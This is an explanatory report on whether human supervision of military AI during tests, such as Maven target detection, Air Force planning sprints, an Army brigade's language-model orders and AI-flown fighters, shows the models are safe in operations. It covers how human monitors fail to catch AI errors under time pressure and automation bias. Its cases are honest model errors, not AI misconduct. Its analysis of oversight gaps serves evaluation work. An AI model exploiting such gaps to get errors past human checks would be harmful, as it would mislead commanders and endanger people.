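# Human supervision of military AI models during testing, and whether it makes unreliable models safe for operational use

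## What does it mean to test a military AI model under human supervision?

Before armed forces use AI models in operations, they test them, usually with people who approve the models' outputs, watch them work or stand ready to take over. Human supervision means any arrangement in which a person can check, refuse, correct or stop what an AI system proposes or does. During a test, supervision is meant to keep an unproven model from doing harm. In operational use, the supervisor has to stop whatever errors the model still makes. There can be good evidence that supervision prevents harm during tests but very little evidence that it stops errors in operations.

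The Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps are one example. According to the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), they began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now take place three times a year. The corps used them to develop the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, which is software that offers information or recommendations, such as possible targets, to a person who decides. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the process. Satellites and other sensors supply images, algorithms highlight objects that may be military targets, and an intelligence analyst reviews the highlighted objects. The software then sends the analyst's finding to the people who choose targets, then to a firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. Each exercise starts with simulations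 and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a detection appears on the analyst's screen as a yellow box around an object. If the model mistakenly boxes a farm truck during a test and the analyst rejects the detection, nothing further happens. If she accepts it, someone later in the process may still notice the error, and if nobody does, the round lands on a firing range. But if the model fails to box a real missile launcher, she may have nothing to review, because the boxes are meant to spare her from looking at everything else.

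Supervision worked at least some of the time in these exercises, but it depended on people noticing when an algorithm performed badly. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

### Four kinds of system

Maven's highlighting comes from image classifiers, which are models that label an image or an object in it. Their mistakes are wrong or missing labels. These are the easiest kind of error to check, because the analyst can often compare the labels with the picture, provided it is sharp enough to show whether they are right.

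Language models used for decision support answer questions, summarise reports and suggest courses of action. Their mistakes appear in the text they produce, such as a location that no source gives or a summary that omits the one report contradicting the rest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material. An unfaithful sentence can read as smoothly as a faithful one, so the reader has to check the sources to tell them apart. Errors can also pass from one system to another. CSIS relays a former Maven technology chief's account of language models taking in thousands of image detections and finding patterns in them over time. A mislabelled truck could then reappear in a written assessment, where the reader cannot see the original image.

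Software that steers a vehicle or aircraft issues a stream of control commands, and no person can approve each one. The supervisor instead watches the vehicle's path and may have only seconds to correct a mistake, such as turning towards an obstacle, braking late, or following a false position signal out of the permitted area.

Agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps, choosing which sources to consult, calling other software and handing parts of the task to other agents. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses such systems to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that testers have to judge an agent by its whole sequence of steps, because it can take an unsafe step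 and still reach an acceptable final answer. In one of their scenarios, three agents separately produce a workable supply plan, a sound strike option and a well-aimed plan for collecting intelligence. Each passes inspection alone, and the fault appears only when a planner combines them, because they assume different positions and timetables for the same forces.

### Forms of supervision

The usual labels for supervision describe what a person is in a position to do.

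| Form | The person's role | What the person can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each particular action before the system can take it | Any proposed action that the person recognises as wrong | The person approves a plausible error, or the system never proposes the right action |
| Human on the loop | Watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it | The rest of a wrong action, and later ones | The action finishes before the person reacts |
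| Safety pilot or safety operator | Sits at working controls and takes over from the software | A crash or a departure from the test area | Too little time or height remains to recover |
| Shadow mode | Records outputs from real inputs; nobody acts on them | All direct harm from the outputs | The trial gives no evidence of how people would have handled the errors |

The Scarlet Dragon analyst is in the loop for objects the model highlights, but she hardly supervises its handling of objects it passes over unless someone also searches the remaining images.

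A safety pilot makes it possible to fly immature software, but if the armed forces later fly the aircraft without one, they will be operating a system they did not test. The Department of War treats the removal of human operators as a distinct testing problem and set out to write a separate guidebook on it. Shadow mode is the safest arrangement in the table. Nobody corrects the model's errors during the test, so this arrangement gives the cleanest record of them but does not test the supervisors.

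A supervisor who is allowed to intervene may still be unable to. Richard and colleagues list what a supervisor needs: an accurate understanding of the system, awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene and the time to do so. In their scenario, an officer approves changes to the assignment of units while the software produces recommendations at its own pace. The busier the battle, the less time the officer has for each recommendation, and once the officer approves nearly all of them, the software is in effect making the decisions. Something close to this has happened in practice. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, relays one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That officer was in the loop by any formal definition. Speed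 is only part of the explanation. People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves.

### Developmental testing, operational testing and the decision to field

In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check that the system meets its specification, for instance by running a classifier on images that its developers kept out of training. With older equipment, testers could hope to cover the relevant conditions thoroughly, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says this is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can alter them, and developers change the configuration so quickly that results from one version may not carry over to the next.

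Operational testing checks whether a system works for its mission when ordinary military users operate it under realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the cybersecurity part of an operational test may have to cover maintainers, the help desk and user training as well as the equipment. For AI, the Department of Defense manual adds a set of test data that shares no item with the training data and that testers do not show to developers. It also has testers measure the users, including their ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) go further in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, calling for human users to be involved throughout a system's life. However, the manual has a large gap because, as issued in December 2024, it excludes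 generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature.

In practice the two stages can overlap. Scarlet Dragon served as a series of operational tests while developers worked beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. This is a good way to fix faults, but it means the version the soldiers tested may not be the one they use a few months later.

Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and separate both from the decision to field the system. The authority that makes this decision is typically outside the test organisation and weighs the results against operational need, cost and schedule. It can therefore accept a model with known weaknesses because the need is urgent, and cite human supervision as the safeguard. The tests may or may not have covered whether that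 supervision works.

### Reliability, false alarms and misses

Here, reliability means how consistently a system performs a stated task correctly under stated conditions. Testers can measure it for a specific task, such as finding missile launchers in daylight satellite images of desert, but not for one as vague as "finding targets". A system's operating limits are the stated tasks, places, targets and conditions for which it has passed its tests and gained approval. A reliability figure does not apply outside those limits.

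A detection model can fail in two directions. In a false alarm it flags something that is not a target; in a miss it fails to flag something that is. Two standard measures, both in the Department of Defense manual, keep these apart:

- Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections. Low precision means many false alarms.
- Recall = correct detections ÷ all real targets present. Low recall means many misses.

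Accuracy, the third common measure, is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Suppose an invented test has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, and the model flags 90 of the launchers and 300 ordinary trucks. It has made 310 mistakes in 10,000 cases, so its model error rate, the share of its own outputs that are wrong before any human correction, is 3.1 percent. Its accuracy is 96.9 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent a model would score by flagging nothing. Recall is 90 percent. Precision is 90 out of 390, or 23 percent, so more than three of every four boxes on the analyst's screen are wrong.

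A model with low precision can still be useful, but it depends on whoever sorts its detections. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, yet during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

An average score can also hide poor performance in some conditions. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a digest of 2024 reporting by Bloomberg, reported that Maven made correct identifications about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. Those figures are too old to describe the present models, but they show why a unit in a forest would learn little from a score based mostly on desert tests.

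Averages are least informative about errors that are rare and grave. Suppose ten of the 10,000 vehicles in the invented test are ambulances, and the model labels every one a launcher. Added to the other errors, those ten lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, from 96.9 to 96.8 percent. If the testers had instead drawn a random sample of 500 vehicles, there would be about a 60 percent chance that it contained no ambulances, in which case the results would not show the fault.

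Larger samples help only if testers sort the cases sensibly. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. The other pulls the screening unit away from the main force an hour before that force is committed. A test designer who files both under "reassignment of a unit" and samples only one may examine the harmless move and never see the dangerous one. The expert practices in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) therefore call on testers to identify possible catastrophic errors individually and plan how to prevent, detect and remedy each.

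### A safe test and safe use

Human supervision limits the harm from a model's errors during a test, but the test conditions also help a great deal. The targets are practice targets, the range is clear of people, and a controller can halt the exercise. If an analyst accepts a farm truck as a target, the only result is a log entry. A test can therefore end without injury even if the model made many errors and its supervisors caught few of them.

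In operations the supervisor has to stop the error itself, and most of that help is gone. An enemy hides, deceives and jams, and may do so in ways that no tester tried. The supervisor also has far more to check. Army leaders told Probasco's team they hoped firing units could make 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. According to Manson, as reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check them eroded. A supervisor who reliably catches errors at a few dozen cases a day may not do so at these rates, and a quiet exercise cannot show whether they would.

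A harder exercise could partly settle this. Testers can run the system at wartime speed, plant errors on purpose and count how many the users stop. According to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), the think tank CNAS's summary of nearly two years of talks, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed to treat human-machine teaming as an integral part of test design. Their full text lists whether operators can supervise the system under operational conditions as a key thing to determine. The methods for testing AI agents are less settled. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices but left evidence for effective supervision as a priority for later research, because it depends on experiments with human subjects, which their collection did not include.

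Even the most reassuring episode from Scarlet Dragon, in which operators switched off a failing algorithm, applies only partly to war. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Switching the algorithm off in an exercise causes some delay. A unit at war that was staffed for the software would have only 20 people to do by hand what once took 2,000, so it would have a strong reason to leave the algorithm on.

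## How do military units run these tests, and what have they found?

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments that compare people working alone against AI tools, or against people using those tools. It calls them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasts about two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas, where software developers work beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

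### The Air Force's planning experiments

The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with one step of targeting, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that six companies and one military software team watched crews do the job without help and then built tools to assist them. The software recommended options and the people made the choice. In the final runs, people working without the tools competed against people using them, and the Air Force compared the two groups on speed, number of options and quality.

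The software took roughly 8 seconds and the human team took 16 minutes, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiment, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He also said the software generated ten courses of action, or candidate plans, while the human team generated three. The Department of War says the machines generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams, but neither account gives the counting method.

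The department reported that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. It added that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Testers observed the 70 percent rate, while the higher figure is a projection.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and no crew could check all 300 in the time available. A battle manager needs only one good option per target, so the bad options matter most if they appear near the top of the list. The department did not publish how well the tools ranked their options.

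Claude described one bad option, in which the software matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can blind such a weapon. He thought the short preparation time was partly to blame, and said a person would have to check the software's options for the foreseeable future.

The third sprint, in September 2025, covered broader problems. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to work on tasks such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose home base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force public affairs writer Deb Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same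 standard. The organisers watched for hallucinations and saw none.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described several features of the experiment that favoured the software. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered it under the deliberately imposed time pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings into a form its software could read. A headquarters at war would have to do that preparation itself or go without it.

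The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would perform on familiar problems. The 97 percent figure is for one tool, and the Air Force has not published scores for the others. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

The third sprint also did little to test the weakness that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, and Henley's examples are closed airfields and delays rather than clouds that blind a weapon. A search for hallucinations might also miss this kind of mistake, because a plan can ignore the forecast without containing any invented facts.

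It is also hard to learn about supervision from these numbers, because they compare people with software rather than measuring how well people work with it. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said that using them had increased her trust in the system. Neither she nor Ohlund reported whether users who trusted the tools still noticed the bad plans.

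In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and the third added the supporting forces each option would need. Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that where his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to finish one tasking a week earlier, they could finish five or six with the tool. But by then his team had also had a week of practice, and the developers had been changing the software in response to the operators' comments, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

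Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. According to Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the operators served as "expert evaluators" who looked for limitations in the software and reported them to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to find faults. The Air Force presumably has a record of the faults they found, but it has published no counts, and Ohlund said the analysis was still under way.

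The July 2026 sprint had a more useful design. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that crews did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, while software measured how each run went. The scenarios included mid-action changes to the rules of engagement. Comparing a crew's runs with and without the tools shows what the tools add, provided the crew has not simply learned from the baseline runs. The Air Force said that a well-designed team of people and machines could free up an operator's attention, but it again gave no accuracy figures or error counts.

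### An Army brigade plans a defence

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the Army's 101st Airborne Division tried language models during a mock battle. In April 2026 it spent a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. Three of its staff officers later described the experience for the Modern War Institute at West Point and recommended five uses to other brigades:

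- extracting tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order
- drafting the analysis of the mission for the staff to correct
- turning a spoken plan into a written order
- drafting the order's supporting documents and keeping them consistent as the plan changed
- generating awkward questions about the plan's weak points

The officers thought the third use was the most important. Their lead planner stood at a map and described the defence aloud for 20 minutes while other officers added details and a tool transcribed what they said. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. Over the rotation they produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours, which left two-thirds of the planning time for the units that had to carry them out.

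Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters that the battalions finished their defences 72 hours early and held off the opposing force. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI let the brigade issue a warning order, the early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing, in under half an hour. His staff officers said it took less than an hour. Either would be quick, and extra days to rehearse and lay obstacles would help any defence. But no comparable brigade fought the same battle without AI, so the result cannot show how much the software contributed.

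People checked the drafts before the brigade issued them and found serious errors. The software gave wrong unit designations and reversed phase lines, the map lines commanders use to coordinate movement. It invented plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some of its estimates of movement time were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers wrote that any one of these errors could have led to friendly fire or a missed link-up if it had reached the troops. They credited the section chiefs, who refused to treat the software's output as validated.

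This is good evidence that a trained staff can catch such errors when it expects them and has most of a day to plan, but it does not show that the staff caught all of them. The officers gave no count, and they could not have reported errors that everyone missed. Other uses may have received less checking. Bell said that AI processed all of the more than 25,000 short reports that reached the brigade's intelligence section in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds around the clock. Neither he nor his officers said how much of the resulting analysis anyone reviewed.

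The brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action. Bell's reason was technical: "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space." His staff officers argued from doctrine that the commander and staff should decide where to concentrate forces and what risk to accept, which they do at this stage of planning. A better model could meet Bell's objection but not theirs. The rotation tested neither reason, because the plans officer never asked the software for a course of action. Bell did think AI could be used to test plans that people had already made.

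Other parts of the Army are pursuing the use that the brigade avoided. The Army Research Laboratory designed a tool called COA-GPT to speed up this kind of planning and has brought it to a large Army experiment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The brigade's decision doesn't necessarily conflict with the Air Force's 97 percent figure, because the Air Force's best tool worked from tidy data about missiles and jammers, while the brigade had to fit soldiers and obstacles to a particular piece of ground.

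The brigade's tools also ran on an unclassified, connected network that nobody was attacking. The staff officers warned that the same tools might not be available in a war and advised units to rehearse planning without them. In DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Bell said of technology in general that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it".

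### Scarlet Dragon and the Maven accuracy figures

The 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises tested a narrower task, finding military objects in images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a summer 2020 exercise in which the software detected a decommissioned tank and soldiers confirmed the detection before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

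In the corps's evaluations, Maven's algorithms were about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for soldiers, according to figures that became public in 2024. Bloomberg reported, according to Nordot, that the task was to identify a tank and that the algorithms' accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

Those figures describe the software and the soldiers separately, but in the exercises the software searched first and analysts reviewed what it had highlighted. The combined result could be better or worse than 84 percent. Analysts who searched every image and used the software as a second opinion might find tanks they would otherwise have missed, but those who checked only what the software highlighted would miss every tank it had passed over. Suppose, for illustration, that the software highlighted 60 percent of the tanks and analysts correctly confirmed 84 percent of those. Together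 they would find about half of the tanks, fewer than either would find alone.

These figures are old, but nobody has published newer ones. An article in War on the Rocks after the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which US forces used Maven to choose targets, called them the most recent public test data. It added that the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking infrastructure to measure whether the gap has narrowed. CSIS, by contrast, writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024. This is plausible after two years of development, but CSIS is describing the whole system and gives no accuracy figure for its detections. Newer unpublished figures may well exist, since Probasco reports that the programme hired a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously.

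In a more recent exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1 in December 2025, an artillery brigade practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through Maven, according to the Department of War. This tested whether the data could reach a launcher on the move. The 2024 figures mostly concerned a separate question, whether the data was correct.

### AI pilots with a person aboard

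Test flights are supervised differently, because a person on board can take over the controls. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School have let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot, but DARPA did not announce who won. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

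The lack of takeovers is encouraging evidence about flight safety, because it means the AI did nothing in those dogfights that the safety pilots thought dangerous enough to stop. But the engineers kept changing the software, so the 21 flights were not 21 trials of the same system. The flights also give little indication of how well the AI would fight, since an aircraft can fly safely and still lose a dogfight.

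On three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur agent in mock battles beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter and prompted the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real aircraft, a Gripen D. The pilot sat in the Gripen E's cockpit throughout and could take back control.

The Gripen pilot had to supervise both the AI's flying and its prompts to fire. He could feel a dangerous manoeuvre and correct it at once. A bad prompt to fire would be harder to recognise, because at that range both the pilot and the AI depend on the aircraft's sensors and data links for information about the enemy. A flight with no takeovers would not show how often the pilot would have accepted a bad prompt. Saab presented the flights as a success but did not publish counts of errors or takeovers.

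### NATO's targeting trials in Latvia

NATO began trials in Latvia in October 2026, at the Ādaži military base and the new Sēlija training grounds. UA.News' *NATO begins testing new defense technologies in Latvia* (2026) lists three strands: communications, defence against drones, and Next Generation Targeting, a programme for striking distant targets. Nearly 100 companies are taking part. The communications strand is scheduled to end in late October with the NATO FUSE event.

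IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* describes the aims of the targeting strand but gives no results. AI may sift sensor data and suggest options, while people keep the authority to decide on an attack. One stated aim is to more than halve the time between receiving information and making a decision. If NATO succeeds, some of the saving may come from faster data links, which would leave the human reviewer as much time as before, but some may come from shortening the review. To find out whether supervision remains as effective, NATO would have to measure how many bad suggestions people reject at the old and new pace.

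### When tests fail

The armed forces and companies behind most of these trials described them as successes. But the American company Anduril had some conspicuous failures in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation published that November, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running the company's software failed and sat idle in the water during a Navy exercise off California in May. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and possible loss of life. In August a test of Anvil, the company's system for intercepting drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons, and that testing is meant to find failures.

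Much of this reply is true. Engineers can repair a fault that appears on a test range, and if they never see one, their tests may be too easy. The X-62A team probably rewrote so much software because early versions had faults. A military customer should worry more about a supplier that reports no failures than about one that reports several and can explain them.

But a failure is useful only if the engineers find its cause, correct it and run the test again under conditions at least as hard. Even then, they have fixed only the fault they found. A fault that would do little harm in a simulator can endanger the crews of nearby boats in an exercise at sea, and its appearance there suggests that earlier testing was too easy. The sailors were warning about this danger to crews, which remains even though tests are supposed to find failures.

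The argument can also be used to excuse any failure. If a successful test counts as evidence that the system works, and a failed one counts as evidence that the testing works, no result can count against using the system. Testers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would delay or end the programme.

### What the trials measured

Some trials measured the software by itself, and others measured people using it. Few have enough published data to show how often the software or its users were wrong.

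| Trial | What it measured | Published result on quality | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven figures, 2024 | Software and soldiers separately | 60 percent correct against 84 percent | Results for soldiers using the software |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Software flying, with safety pilots aboard | No takeovers | Who won, and the AI's tactical errors |
| Second DASH sprint, July 2025 | People with and without tools | "On par"; 70 percent valid in one case | Error counts for either group |
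| Third DASH sprint, September 2025 | Software and people separately | 97 percent valid for the best tool, 48 percent for people | Scores for the other tools and for people using them |
| Fort Polk, April 2026 | A staff using the tools | A list of the kinds of error caught | How many errors there were, and how many the staff missed |
| MASH, May 2026 | People using linked tools | None | Method of scoring and error counts |
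| DASH sprint, July 2026 | Crews with and without tools | None | Accuracy and error counts |

None of them published a catch rate, which is the share of the model's errors that the human supervisor notices and stops. To calculate one, testers need a full list of the model's errors, including those that nobody noticed at the time. The third DASH sprint produced something close to such a list, because evaluators judged whether each plan was valid, but the Air Force did not report how users responded to the invalid ones. At Fort Polk, the staff reviewed the software's work, but nobody has published a complete list of its errors to compare with the ones they caught. A future sprint could measure the catch rate if evaluators scored the plans before an ordinary crew reviewed them.

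## What does a successful supervised test show about the model itself?

During the Fort Polk rotation, the brigade's software reversed phase lines in draft orders, and the staff corrected them before the orders went out. An evaluator who graded only the finished orders would have had no reason to mark the software down. This masking problem arises when a person corrects a model during a test. The final result measures the person and the model together, so the model's own error rate is unknown unless someone recorded it separately.

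To keep that record, testers need to save the model's unedited output, the person's response, the final decision and the right answer for every case, including those in which the person changed nothing. A planning tool that saves only the latest version of a document overwrites the model's mistakes as people correct them.

### Two models with the same test result

The residual error rate is the share of cases in which a model error gets past the supervisor:

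residual error rate = model error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an armed force tests two models. Model A is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and its supervisors catch 80 percent of the errors. Model B is wrong in 4 percent of cases, and its supervisors catch half of the errors. In both tests, errors go uncaught in 2 percent of cases, so a report that gave only final results would make the models look equal. The force then uses both models in operations, where the supervisors are busier and their catch rates halve.

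| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Catch rate in the test | 80% | 50% |
| Residual error rate in the test | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate in operations | 40% | 25% |
| Residual error rate in operations | 6% | 3% |
| Errors past the supervisor in 1,000 cases | 60 | 30 |

Neither model has changed, but twice as many errors now get through from Model A, because its test result depended more on its supervisors. If the supervisors stopped checking, 100 errors would get through from Model A and 40 from the other model. A residual error rate of 2 percent could come from a model that is wrong 2 percent of the time and supervisors who catch nothing, or from a model that is always wrong and supervisors who catch 98 percent of its errors.

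Testers need separate figures for the model and its supervisors, even though the armed forces will use them together. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in businesses, proposes reporting the reliability, supervision workload and cost of a specific combination of people and software instead of certifying the agent alone. This is sensible as long as the combination stays the same. But military units rotate their people, developers release new versions, and a war can multiply the number of cases. With separate figures, testers can estimate the residual error rate after such a change.

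### Where the formula misleads

The formula uses a single catch rate, but people catch some errors much more easily than others. An analyst will probably reject a missile launcher that the model has placed in the middle of a lake, but may well accept one on the wrong stretch of a plausible road.

Suppose that Model A makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are plausible. Its supervisors catch 95 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the plausible ones, or 80 errors in total. The developers then remove 60 of the obvious errors, which lowers the model error rate from 10 to 4 percent. If the overall catch rate stayed at 80 percent, the number of errors getting through would fall from 20 to 8. The actual number is 17, of which 16 are plausible errors. The overall catch rate has dropped to 57.5 percent, although the supervisors catch each kind of error at the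 same rate as before. Testers can predict the correct number by applying the formula to each kind of error separately and adding the results.

Supervisors may also become less effective as errors become rarer. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a supervisor can find it harder to keep a vehicle safe as its software matures. They want a safety case for road tests to cover both the expected failures and how well supervisors cope when failures occur at the expected frequency. The share of errors that supervisors catch in an early, error-prone version of a model is a poor guide to the share they will catch in a later one.

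The formula also leaves out correct outputs that supervisors reject. A supervisor who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100 percent and be useless. If each rejection of a correct output counts as a wrong decision, and supervisors always put right the errors they catch, the full calculation is:

share of wrong decisions = model error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − model error rate) × share of correct outputs rejected

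If supervisors reject 5 percent of correct outputs, Model A and its supervisors get 6.5 percent of decisions wrong in the test, compared with 10 percent for the model alone. Model B and its supervisors get 6.8 percent wrong, compared with 4 percent for the model alone. An armed force might still prefer to keep Model B's supervisors. Rejecting a real launcher may let it fire, while accepting an ambulance as a target may kill the people inside. A commander can reasonably accept many mistakes of one kind to avoid a few of the other.

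Finally, an intervention does not prove that the model was about to cause harm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, but its observations do not establish how a dangerous situation would have developed if the system had stayed on. The cause of a disengagement can also be unclear, because it may follow the driver's input, a cancellation or the system switching itself off. A cautious safety pilot will also take over more often than a trusting one with the same software. The absence of takeovers in the X-62A dogfights therefore depended partly on how much the safety pilots were willing to tolerate.

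Rejected recommendations are just as hard to interpret. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) discusses the selective labels problem, in which a person's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it. If an officer rejects a target in wartime, nobody may ever find out what the object was, so counting the rejection as a model error assumes that the officer was right. This is much less of a problem on a test range, because the testers put the objects there and know what each one is. But they can use that knowledge to check the model's recommendations only if they record them along with the final decisions.

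### Separating the model from its supervisors

The most direct way to measure a model's error rate is to run it without anyone correcting it. Testers can do this with stored data, and the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises them to finish such testing before building the model into a larger system. The department's manual on operational testing makes testing the model on its own optional, but the test strategy must include measures of the model's performance.

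Shadow mode tests the model on live inputs, where it can perform very differently than on stored data. *The silent trial* describes a medical model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when it ran on new patients in real time, with its predictions hidden from the clinicians. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data. If the clinicians had been using the model and correcting its errors, their skill could have hidden the drop.

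Shadow mode leaves the supervisors untested, and it also needs correct answers to compare the outputs with. If testers use the staff's own decisions, they measure agreement rather than accuracy. Shadow mode is less informative for software that steers a vehicle, because the real vehicle does not follow the model's commands. Once those commands differ from the actual steering, the model is responding to a situation that its own steering would not have produced. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, notes that researchers conduct and report silent trials (shadow-mode tests) in widely different ways, and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them. A claim that a model passed in shadow mode therefore means little unless the testers explain how they scored it.

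To study the supervisor as well, testers can record a person's judgement before showing the model's output. For example, an analyst might mark the tanks in an image, see the model's detections and then give a final answer. The record shows whether she corrected mistakes or abandoned correct answers after seeing the detections. It also shows how far her mistakes overlap with the model's, which can't be determined from their separate scores. Suppose software finds 60 of 100 tanks and soldiers find 84. The software adds nothing to what the soldiers find if their 84 include all of its 60, but the two together could find all 100 if the software finds the 16 that the soldiers miss.

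*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this idea mathematically. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's cues, or pieces of evidence, that the human already has. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would always do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. If the person combines it imperfectly, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. One such error is treating agreement as independent confirmation. If an analyst and a model both mistake the same shadow for a gun barrel, their agreement should not make her more confident.

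Recording the human judgement first changes the task. An analyst who has already searched an image is more likely to notice the model's mistakes than one who looks only at its detections. The measured catch rate will therefore probably be higher than in ordinary use, unless the armed forces also require users to record their judgement first in operations, which would give up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

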